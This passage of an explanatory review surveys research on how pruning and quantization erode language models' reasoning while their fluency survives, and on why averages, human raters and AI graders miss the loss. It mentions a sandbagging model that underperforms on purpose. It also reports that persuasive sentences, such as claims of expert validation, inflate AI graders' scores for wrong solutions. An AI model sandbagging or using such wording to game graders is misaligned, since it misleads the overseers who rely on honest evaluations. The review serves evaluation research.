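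The lighter retraining on general prompts had worked better than practicing on the task for both models, bringing the same pruned Llama to 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral to 18.2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised a slightly less pruned Mistral to 28.5%, but further training lowered the score. None of these methods came close to restoring the original scores, whereas a sandbagging model can sometimes recover after a single demonstration.

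### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral. This is less precise than disabling selected neurons, but it doesn't require searching for the parts that matter. Removing some layers made little difference, while removing others caused mathematics or code scores to collapse. The depth of these critical layers varied by model and task. Summarization stayed largely stable, except when removing a layer made all of the model's text degenerate.

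The researchers measured degeneration by how often a model repeated four-word sequences and how similar its responses were to one another. The text stayed largely normal by these measures near the layers where Qwen's and Llama's mathematics and code scores collapsed. These measures don't test grammar or coherence, but the stable summaries suggest that the models could still write.

Removing layer 24 from Mistral had the opposite effect. Its text became far more repetitive, but its task scores didn't fall because it still gave a valid answer before it started rambling. Repetitive text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of reasoning.

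In one example, a pruned model was asked how many eggs a man collects in a week if he has 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. The model set out the right steps in clear English, but it calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448, which is also wrong. The correct answer is 1,344.

A mistake like this could come from losing track partway through a long answer. To rule that out, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable next token, so the models didn't have to write out a solution. Removing certain middle layers of Llama still cut its accuracy sharply, which shows that the damage affected calculation as well as the writing of long solutions. With 25% of layers removed, accuracy across three models averaged 29%, where random guessing would give 10%. Retraining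 brought Llama back to 50%, compared with 60% when intact.

This test only ranks ten digits by probability, yet it reveals lost reasoning, as Han and colleagues' paired problems do. Likelihood scoring therefore doesn't always hide the loss.

Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a similar basic failure in code. The model produced far more mismatched brackets, such as a square bracket closed with a round one. A person might overlook this error, but it stops the program from running.

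### How scoring changes which layers seem to matter

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the resulting models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods used likelihoods, either of the answer options or of the answer's text as a continuation. The third had the model generate text until it gave an answer.

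Under both likelihood methods, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate answers to the same questions, removing middle and later layers also lowered their scores substantially. An engineer who checked only likelihood scores would therefore conclude that most of the later layers were safe to delete.

The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because a model may be able to identify the right option and still fail to generate an answer in the required form. GSM8K gives more direct evidence. Removing certain middle or late layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its score by more than 50 percentage points. On HellaSwag, a likelihood-scored test of choosing a sensible continuation, removing an early layer lowered Llama's score by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one had almost no effect.

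### Why a pruned model can pass a multiple-choice exam

Part of the reason is that a model's answer can be settled long before its last layer. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted each layer's output into scores for the answer options, as if that layer were the last. They then subtracted the score of the highest-scoring wrong option from that of the correct option. In Llama3-8B, the average difference became positive at around layer 18 of 32 and stayed positive.

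Removing layers after the correct option had taken the lead did little harm, but accuracy collapsed once pruning reached earlier layers. Qwen3-4B, where the correct option took the lead only at layer 30 of 36, tolerated much less pruning. Across models and tasks, the later the lead appeared, the less pruning a model could undergo before its accuracy collapsed (a correlation of −0.96).

A multiple-choice exam question also needs only one choice, while a written solution needs many correct tokens in a row. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step is right 99.8% of the time, the model solves about 90% of such problems. If pruning lowers that accuracy to 98%, the model solves only about 36%, yet a test that scored one step at a time would show a drop of less than two percentage points. Real mistakes aren't independent, and models sometimes correct them, but a small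 loss per step can still cause a large loss over a long solution.

The answer options also help, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both in writing and by picking from a list, then set half of the model's weights to zero. On 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones, the model could no longer write the accepted answer but still picked it from the list. Smaller Qwen models tended to lose both abilities. Strict marking may exaggerate some of these losses. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, Qwen3-8B wrote "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterward, which is vaguer but not false. The study also tested short factual answers, not reasoning, and removed scattered weights rather than whole layers.

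### Long solutions break first

Removing layers especially hurts performance on problems that need thousands of tokens of working. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME score was near zero by the time 10% of the layers were gone. With two or three layers missing, letting the model think for longer helped little.

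This damage was often easy to see. Removing one layer, chosen by Block Influence, from another model, s1.1-7B, raised the share of its responses that got stuck repeating themselves from 30% to 83%. Retraining on worked solutions cut that share to zero, which removed the warning sign for readers without restoring the model's reasoning. On one AIME problem, the pruned model correctly found that a certain prime number was 17, then endlessly repeated a true statement about it that didn't advance the solution. After retraining, it wrote an orderly solution that took the prime to be 11 and gave a final answer of 5 instead of the correct 110.

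Some of the drop in scores on long problems may have little to do with reasoning. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) zeroed individual weights in reasoning models and retested them on problems that the intact models had solved. In one model with 7 billion weights, zeroing 60% of the weights instead of 50% raised the share of responses that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, but raised the share that finished with a wrong answer only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished responses already contained the correct answer. An evaluator who grades only final answers would count all of these as failures of reasoning. But a failure to stop can't explain the errors on Shrestha and colleagues' one-digit sums.

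The damage also depends on which parts of the model are removed. In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) removed seven of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, chosen by their Block Influence scores, without retraining. The model's AIME score fell from 72% to zero. When they instead removed the same number of weights by trimming neurons inside 14 layers, keeping all 40 layers, it still scored 64%.

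The model with missing layers also scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give any usable answer. Heavy layer pruning without retraining can therefore damage a model so badly that users would soon notice.

### Does more retraining repair the damage?

The chipmaker NVIDIA retrained a pruned model on far more text. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and trained the remainder on 94 billion tokens to match the original's predictions. The resulting model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, scored 58.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the original, and 16.8% on GSM8K, compared with 48.6%. A version of the same size that kept all its layers but made them narrower scored 41.2% on GSM8K.

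Shrestha and colleagues gave the Minitron model further training on answers from an intact model, but it reached only 23.9% on GSM8K. On the one-digit sums, pruning had cut accuracy from 58% to 13%, and the model still had large deficits after all its retraining. The researchers treat this case as only suggestive, because it differs from their own experiments in how many layers NVIDIA removed, how it chose them and what data it used for retraining.

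NVIDIA got much better results after additional training, which included worked mathematics and code. That version scored 71.1% on GSM8K, or 85% of the comparable Llama score, and kept 88% of the MMLU score, so the gap in retained performance between the two tests had almost closed. But on HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 42.7% against Llama's 72.6%.

With still more training, the pattern can reverse. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI pruned a 24-billion-weight model in stages, making it both shallower and narrower, and trained the smaller versions on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 3 billion weights, scored 60.1% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 55.8% for the original. Its MMLU score was lower, at 70.7% compared with 81.0%, and its score on trivia questions fell from 79.3% to 59.2%. These results show that a model with fewer layers doesn't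 have to reason poorly. They don't show that the pruned model recovered the same reasoning it had lost, because the gain in mathematics may have come from the new training data.

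## Does quantization damage reasoning before it damages fluency?

Quantization keeps all of a model's layers but makes its numbers less precise. In most tests, using 8 bits per number caused no measurable loss in performance, and storing only the weights in 4 bits caused little. With 3-bit weights, many models lose much of their ability to solve hard problems but can still solve easy ones. Quantized models also lose rare facts and the meanings of rare words, so the damage extends beyond reasoning.

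### Rounding a model's numbers

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each weight. With b bits, a number can take only 2ᵇ different values, which is 256 values for 8 bits, 16 for 4 bits and 8 for 3 bits. The usual method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a group:

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

q = round(x / s) + z

x̂ = s × (q − z)

Here x is the original number, s is the step between neighboring values, q is the whole number the software stores, and x̂ is the number the model uses. The offset z makes the stored numbers start at zero.

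Suppose a group has four weights: −0.70, −0.12, 0.04 and 0.80. They span 1.50, so the 4-bit step is 1.50/15, or 0.10. With an offset of 7, the software stores 0, 6, 7 and 15, and the model uses −0.70, −0.10, 0.00 and 0.80. At 3 bits the step grows to about 0.21, and the model uses −0.64, −0.21, 0.00 and 0.86.

A single extreme value makes the rounding coarser for every weight in its group. If the last weight were 8.00 instead of 0.80, the 4-bit step would be 0.58 and both middle weights would become zero. Engineers therefore often compute a separate step for every 128 weights. Two popular methods reduce the damage further. GPTQ chooses the rounding that best preserves each layer's output, and AWQ rescales the weights so that the most important ones lose less precision. Both methods involve running the model on a sample of text, called calibration data, to measure how it behaves.

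Engineers can quantize three kinds of numbers:

- **Weights** stay fixed after training, and rounding them makes the model smaller.
- **Activations** are the numbers that the model computes as text passes through its layers. Rounding them as well makes the arithmetic cheaper.
- **The KV cache** stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. It grows with the length of the text, so rounding it helps most with long solutions.

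A company that serves a model online can do any of this without telling its users, who can then judge the model only by its answers.

### How many bits does reasoning need?

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned to reason from solutions written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how quantization changed the average scores of four of these models, in percentage points, on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. Each figure comes from whichever quantization method worked best.

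| What the researchers quantized | 1.5B weights | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache to 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights to 4 bits | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Cache to 4 bits | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weights to 3 bits | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Cache to 3 bits | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

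The small gains at 8 bits are probably noise. Quantizing only the weights or only the cache to 4 bits lowered scores by less than two points at every model size. The more aggressive settings lowered scores further, with the largest drops in the smaller models.

The number of bits predicts the damage poorly unless one also knows the method. With a 4-bit cache, the 7B model averaged 61.6% under one method and 6.3% under another, which couldn't handle some extreme values in that model. Calibration data matters too. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to reduce Qwen3-4B's weights to 3 bits. The model averaged 73% at full precision, 65% when they calibrated it on worked math solutions, and 28% when they used Wikipedia text. An engineer could therefore destroy much of a model's reasoning by calibrating on ordinary text.

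Liu and colleagues also found that quantization lowered scores up to four times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. When they quantized everything in the 32B model to 4 bits, its score fell by 4.2 points on AIME and 1.4 on MATH-500 (a set of math problems of mixed difficulty), and didn't change on GSM8K. The AIME drop was only five problems out of 120, but the gap between hard and easy problems can be much larger at 3 bits. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. With 3-bit AWQ, its AIME score fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, while its GSM8K score went from 95.7% to 95.9%.

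### Finding the answer and failing to stop

Some quantized models reach the right answer and then change it. Lotfi and colleagues studied this on the MATH-500 problems with a DeepSeek-R1-distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters. Quantizing the model to 3 bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average solution from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

The researchers used GPT-5 to help sort the wrong answers, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as *overthinking* if the tested model reached the correct solution but didn't give it as the final answer.

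| Copy of the 1.5B model | All errors | Overthinking | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 (26%) | 53 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 142 | 39 (27%) | 103 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 168 | 64 (38%) | 104 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 265 | 139 (52%) | 126 |

Overthinking made up half of the errors only under AWQ. Under GPTQ, its share was about the same as in the intact model. Even if the AWQ copy had kept every correct answer it found, it would still have made 126 errors, compared with the intact model's 72. Overthinking therefore explains much of the loss in the worst case, but the model also became worse at finding correct answers.

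To see where the copies diverged, the researchers gave both the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. They used a standard measure called the KL divergence:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the intact model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the quantized model's. D is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4, and the quantized model reverses them. Then D is about 0.08. If rounding lowers the probability of "13" from 0.99 to 0.985, and one other token has the remaining probability in both models, D is about 0.001.

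The quantized copies diverged most from the intact model at words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting. Divergence also increased with the intact model's uncertainty about the next token (a correlation of 0.92). Rounding errors rarely change the choice when one token is much more likely than the others, but when the probabilities are close, they can lead the model to choose "Wait" and reopen a problem it has already solved.

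Lotfi and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words each time the AWQ copy chose a token. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, and accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens didn't reduce overthinking. These results support the explanation, but lowering the hesitation words' scores recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

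These findings mostly agree with Liu and colleagues' results on length. Their mildly quantized models wrote solutions of normal length, but reducing weights to 3 bits or quantizing everything to 4 bits made solutions longer, especially in small models. Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern. Lian and colleagues found that even 4-bit weights made solutions somewhat longer, by an average of 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-30B under GPTQ. Their study used other models and always took the most likely next token, which may explain the difference.

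Unusual length is therefore a useful warning sign in a small, badly damaged model, but a weaker one in a large model. When QwQ-32B lost 17 points on AIME, its solutions grew by only 9%. Many services also hide a model's reasoning, so users would notice overthinking only as a longer wait.

### Does reasoning fail before other abilities?

Lian and colleagues compared how quantization affected scores on six reasoning tests and three general ones: HellaSwag, PIQA (common sense about physical objects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The table shows how many points the average score for each group fell with 3-bit weights. HQQ and ParoQuant are two other quantization methods.

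| Model | Method | Drop in reasoning | Drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPTQ | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | ParoQuant | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | HQQ | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 26.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPTQ | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | AWQ | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | HQQ | 10.4 | 2.3 |

Reasoning fell further in every case except GPTQ on the larger model. The researchers used only 100 questions per test, and 30 for AIME, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between 26.8 and 3.3 is far too large to be chance. The general tests' multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain it either, because GPQA Diamond is also multiple-choice, and the AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B fell from 70% to 44% on it.

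The same copy's scores complicate the idea that reasoning as a whole degrades first. Its AIME score fell from 76.7% to 20.0%, and its score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 92% to 41%, but its GSM8K score fell only from 94% to 89%. GSM8K clearly requires reasoning, but its problems are short and easy for this model. At full precision, Qwen3-4B used about 1,100 tokens to work through a typical GSM8K problem and 21,000 for an AIME problem, and a longer solution gives small errors more chances to add up.

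Lian and colleagues also tested models on multi-turn tasks using software tools. Quantizing Qwen3-4B's weights to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its success rate from 52% to 31%. The average number of tool calls per task barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.4, so monitoring that number alone would not have revealed the drop.

### Losses that perplexity understates

Three studies from 2026 found damage from quantization that may not show up in perplexity. None of them is mainly about reasoning, so they help check whether such damage is limited to reasoning.

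In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized activations to 4 bits in models of about 2 to 4 billion weights. They first applied a "rotation", which mixes the numbers so that no extreme value dominates. With well-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, and accuracy on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory fell by 10–23%. When the models were given a short passage containing the answer, their scores fell by at most 6%.

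The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since a 10% rise in perplexity needn't mean a 10% loss of facts. A better comparison comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where the researchers replaced the rounding error with random noise of similar strength. Perplexity was nearly the same, at 8.94 with the noise and 8.84 with the rounding. But of 777 questions that the intact model got right, the noisy copy missed 506 and the rounded copy missed 227. Within a model, perplexity still put 33 of 34 pairs of settings in the right order.

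The lost facts were mostly obscure. At the best setting, three of the four models lost 43–51% of the answers that none of the other models answered correctly, but only 6–9% of those that all the others answered correctly. The smallest model lost 43% and 19%, respectively.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, came closer to testing fluency. They asked 27 quantized models that people can run on their own computers to use each of 429 rare words in sentences and, separately, to define it. At full precision, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At about 2.6 bits per weight, it denied that "dirge" was a recognized English word, yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe" when asked to use the word. Over the whole list, it included the requested word 91% of the time before quantization and 89% after, but the share of words it could define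 fell from 84% to 48%.

At about 2.6 bits, models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20–67% of the definitions they had gotten right before quantization. Most models with more than about 3 billion weights lost 14% or less. The standard 4-bit versions of models with at least a billion weights showed no significant loss, except for a second build of one model, which lost 5%. In Granite-4.0-H-1B, quantization removed 44% of the definitions of rare words but only 12% of the definitions of common ones, so the greater difficulty of definitions compared with sentences doesn't fully explain the damage.

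Perplexity was again a poor guide to the size of the loss. It rose by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B and by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost under 4% of its definitions.

The researchers checked only whether the requested word appeared, which is easy when the prompt already contains it, and didn't grade the prose. But they did read the output of Qwen2.5-3B. At 3 bits it still wrote fluent English but could define only 47% of the words, down from 89%. At about 2.6 bits it produced strings of digits and fragments of text, and its perplexity rose from 9 to 21,797. Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 showed no such intermediate stage. They lost at most 4% of their definitions at 3 bits, then failed almost completely at 2.6.

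In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Duan compared each feature's activity before and after quantization and called the feature degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9. Rounding Gemma-2-2B's weights to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of its active features, yet its perplexity improved by 5.6%.

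This is the weakest of the three results. The intact model's perplexity was 459 under Duan's main procedure and 46 under a second one, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same source of text. Something in Duan's setup may have been hurting the model's predictions. If so, a small improvement is weak evidence about a model that is working normally. Duan also didn't test whether the degraded features affected the model's answers.

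### Very low precision and training for it

Ordinary evaluations can understate how well a 2-bit model reasons. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that many studies confuse the effects of quantization with those of the prompt, the decoding method and the length limit. It traced the failures to particular stages of a solution, and fixing those stages closed much of the gap with full precision.

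*Quantization-aware training* can also prepare a model for rounding by imitating low precision during training, so that the weights can adapt. With this method, Lian and colleagues' 3-bit Qwen3-4B scored 68%, up from 65% with the best calibration data but still five points below full precision. Its solutions were only about 12% longer than the full-precision model's.

Some developers train models at very low precision from the start. One such model, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, has 2 billion weights that each take one of only three values, or about 1.58 bits per weight. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a way to convert existing models of 1.7 to 235 billion weights to the same precision. On four math and coding tests, the converted Qwen3-4B scored about 9 points higher than BitNet, and the converted Qwen3-1.7B reached about 90% of BitNet's average. These results show that models with 1.58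 bits per weight can do some reasoning, but not which approach preserves more of it, because the models differ in size and training.

### Is it reasoning that fails, or whatever is hardest?

In small models, quantization clearly damages more than reasoning. Performance drops on hard math, obscure facts and rare words, while easy arithmetic and common words hold up better. This may be because quantization adds small errors everywhere, which matter most where a model was barely succeeding. Lotfi and colleagues found divergences at uncertain tokens, which fits this explanation.

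Other evidence fits this pattern less well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that once they knew how many other models shared an answer, a model's own confidence in it did little to help predict whether the model would lose the fact. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which three models of 8 to 9 billion weights lost more of their popular facts than their rare ones when compressed.

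The case that long reasoning fails first is stronger for larger models. With 3-bit AWQ, the AIME score of the 7B model that Lotfi and colleagues tested fell by a third, from 45.6% to 30.0%. In Singh and colleagues' study, no model with at least 7 billion weights lost more than 9% of its rare-word definitions, even at 2.6 bits. These studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough. But Singh and colleagues also cite an analysis of 293 quantized models by Zhou and colleagues (2026), which found that reasoning depended mainly on precision, while memorization depended more on the amount of calibration data. With well-chosen settings, models with at least 4 billion weights kept their memorization scores even at 2 bits.

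None of these studies graded a quantized model's prose alongside its reasoning, so it is harder to say whether reasoning fails before fluency. Models with 3-bit weights probably remain fluent in many cases. QwQ-32B lost more than a fifth of its AIME score but still scored 96% on GSM8K, which it could hardly have done if its writing had become incoherent. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and much larger ones may tolerate 3-bit weights better.

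## Which ordinary evaluations would miss the loss?

People usually judge a language model by its average score on a set of tests, by having a person or another model rate its answers, or by reading its written reasoning. All of these can miss a severe loss of reasoning. An average can hide a large drop on one test if the other scores are stable, and judges who can't solve a problem are often persuaded by wrong answers. A model's written steps may have little to do with how it reached its answer, although checking them one by one can still expose mistakes.

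### How an average hides a large drop

Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a model before and after compressing it, and only one of the tests requires much reasoning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine other tests | 80% | 80% |
| Reasoning test | 80% | 60% |
| Average of all ten | 80% | 78% |

The model now fails twice as many reasoning problems, but its average score across all tests has fallen by only 2 points. The average would be the same if the model had lost 2 points on every test and were still nearly as good as the original at everything, so the average alone doesn't reveal the loss in reasoning.

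The developer might also mistake the 2-point drop for noise. If each test has 100 questions and the developer draws new ones for the second run, chance alone typically shifts the average by about 1.8 points and the reasoning score by about 6. A 20-point drop in reasoning would therefore stand out to anyone who looked at that score separately. If retraining also raised the other nine scores by 2.2 points each, the average would stay almost the same.

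Broad exams have the same problem. If MMLU's 57 subjects all count equally, a model that falls from 85% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, in one subject loses only about 1 point overall.

Real compression can be just as uneven. The 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B lost most of its AIME score but little of its GSM8K score. Reporting each score separately would reveal such a drop if at least one of the tests depends heavily on reasoning.

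### Which tests depend on reasoning?

A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) investigated this by deliberately damaging models. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. When volunteers sorted a sample of the questions by ability, they chose the intended ability 92% of the time.

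The researchers then scored each weight in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by its importance to an ability:

importance = | ∂L/∂θ × θ |

Here θ is the weight and L is the model's error on that ability's questions. The product estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. For each ability, the researchers zeroed the top 1.024% of the weights in the feed-forward blocks and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. They summarized each result as an *Ability Impact Score*:

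AIS = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

If a model falls from 75% to 70% on a test where guessing gives 25%, its AIS is 5/50, or 0.10, meaning it has lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing. A score of zero means the damage had no effect, and a negative score means the model improved.

The table gives the scores for two of the reasoning abilities and the average over all ten abilities.

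| Test | Task | Deductive | Quantitative | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write code | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| MBPP | Write code | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NQ-Open | Write a short factual answer | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K | Write a math solution | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Choose an answer | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| CommonsenseQA | Choose an answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
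| HellaSwag | Choose a continuation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | Choose an answer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| WinoGrande | Choose what a pronoun refers to | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LogiQA | Choose an answer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The two programming tests depended most on quantitative reasoning. GSM8K and Logical Deduction depended moderately on both kinds of reasoning. HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and LogiQA barely depended on either, which is surprising for LogiQA, because it consists of logic questions, and for ARC-Challenge, because people often treat it as a reasoning test.

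A test's format may matter more than its subject. All four tests that required a written answer had higher averages than the six multiple-choice tests. Even on NQ-Open, a test of factual knowledge, scores fell about as much as on GSM8K when models lost quantitative reasoning. Likelihood-scored tests similarly hid damage in pruned models.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Kim and colleagues report no matched random control, so any damage of that size might cause some of the loss. Some of their figures also conflict. For contextual recall on NQ-Open, their reported accuracies imply an AIS of 0.33, but their main table lists 0.09. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

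The study also includes a fluent wrong answer to a word problem. Charisma works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour, so in five days she walks for 200 minutes. A damaged copy wrote a tidy solution but confused the minutes she works with the hours she works, and concluded that she had walked for 12,000 minutes, which is 200 hours in a 40-hour work week. Yet removing the quantitative-reasoning weights lowered the model's GSM8K score only from 77% to 74%, so a test with a few sample questions could easily have missed the damage. When the researchers chose the weights from the whole model, including the attention weights, the score fell to 9%. The sample answer from a copy damaged this way repeated the same calculations until the text ended.

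### Would a human judge notice?

Most people who read Charisma's problem carefully could catch the mistake, but people are much worse at catching mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Students in a preliminary study got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing.

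In the main experiments, participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots always to argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants did not learn whether their final answers were correct, chatbots arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time and those arguing for right answers 38%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed chatbots arguing for wrong answers only 21% of the time and those arguing for right answers 67%.

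Someone using a degraded model is usually in the first situation, because they have no answer key. The comparison isn't exact, since these chatbots were intact models instructed to argue for a position, and a damaged model might argue less well.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, in every language tested, people relied too much on answers worded with certainty. They would probably also rely too much on a degraded model that kept its original confident tone.

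Asking people which answers they prefer would not reliably reveal the loss. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice about whether claims were true. The style that most improved people's accuracy was only middling in popularity, and the most popular style produced no reliable improvement. A developer who relied on such preferences could therefore choose a less helpful model.

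### Would an AI judge notice?

Developers often have another language model grade answers because it is faster and cheaper than hiring experts. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such judges on deliberately wrong solutions to problems from six math benchmarks. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness. On the GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave the wrong solutions an average of 3.6, and GPT-3.5 gave them 4.4.

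The researchers then added persuasive sentences, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, and left the mathematics unchanged. This raised the average score a judge gave on a benchmark by up to 8%. The most effective sentences were claims that the judge had approved of similar reasoning before. GPT-4o was the most resistant judge, but the scores it gave still rose by up to 4.2%.

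The wording mattered much less than the judges' leniency toward wrong solutions. Some of that leniency may be reasonable, because a solution with one error can contain several correct steps. But an evaluator who saw an average score of 3.6 out of 5 would be unlikely to guess that every solution was wrong.

Newer judges still make serious mistakes on harder material. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts and 14 models graded the resulting 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The scale penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

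Two experts grading proofs had an agreement of 0.76. The best AI judge reached only 0.53 when it saw just the problem and the proposed solution. All the AI judges stayed below 0.70 even when they were also given a correct solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each part of a proof. With these aids, Gemini 3 Pro still gave the flawed proofs an average of 1.4 points too many, and Kimi-K2.5 gave them 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh by 0.7 points.

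*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) covers 435 model-written proofs with no planted errors. When OpenAI's o3 graded without a reference solution or marking scheme, it gave the worst proofs 1.7 points too many out of 7. Giving it both removed nearly all of its average bias across the whole set. But the study's best grader, which combined five o3 runs, still sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods even though their central claims were false.

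Some model judges grade inaccurately even with a marking scheme. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), o3-mini and Claude 3.7 had one and still inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. A newer model, o4-mini, came much closer to the human grades.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of its AI grader, which also had reference solutions, correlated with human experts' scores at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. These figures can be consistent with the results above because they compare the average grades of 14 models, so many mistakes on individual proofs cancel out. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a judge that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

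Average scores, however, are useful for comparing a suspect copy with a reference model. An AI judge with good reference solutions might rank the two correctly even if it misgraded many individual answers. A judge without them is riskier because it inflates the scores of the worst proofs most, which makes the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

Having a person check the AI judge helps only somewhat. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They seldom revised their own ratings afterward, whether the AI's rating was right or wrong.

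Of these studies, only the one by Hwang and colleagues isolates the effect of wording on AI judges by keeping the mathematics the same. The others mainly show that judges overlook errors in plausible text. Either way, a damaged model that still writes well can get more credit than it deserves.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps leading to an answer. A model can write a step without using it to reach the answer, so an orderly chain doesn't prove that the model can still reason.

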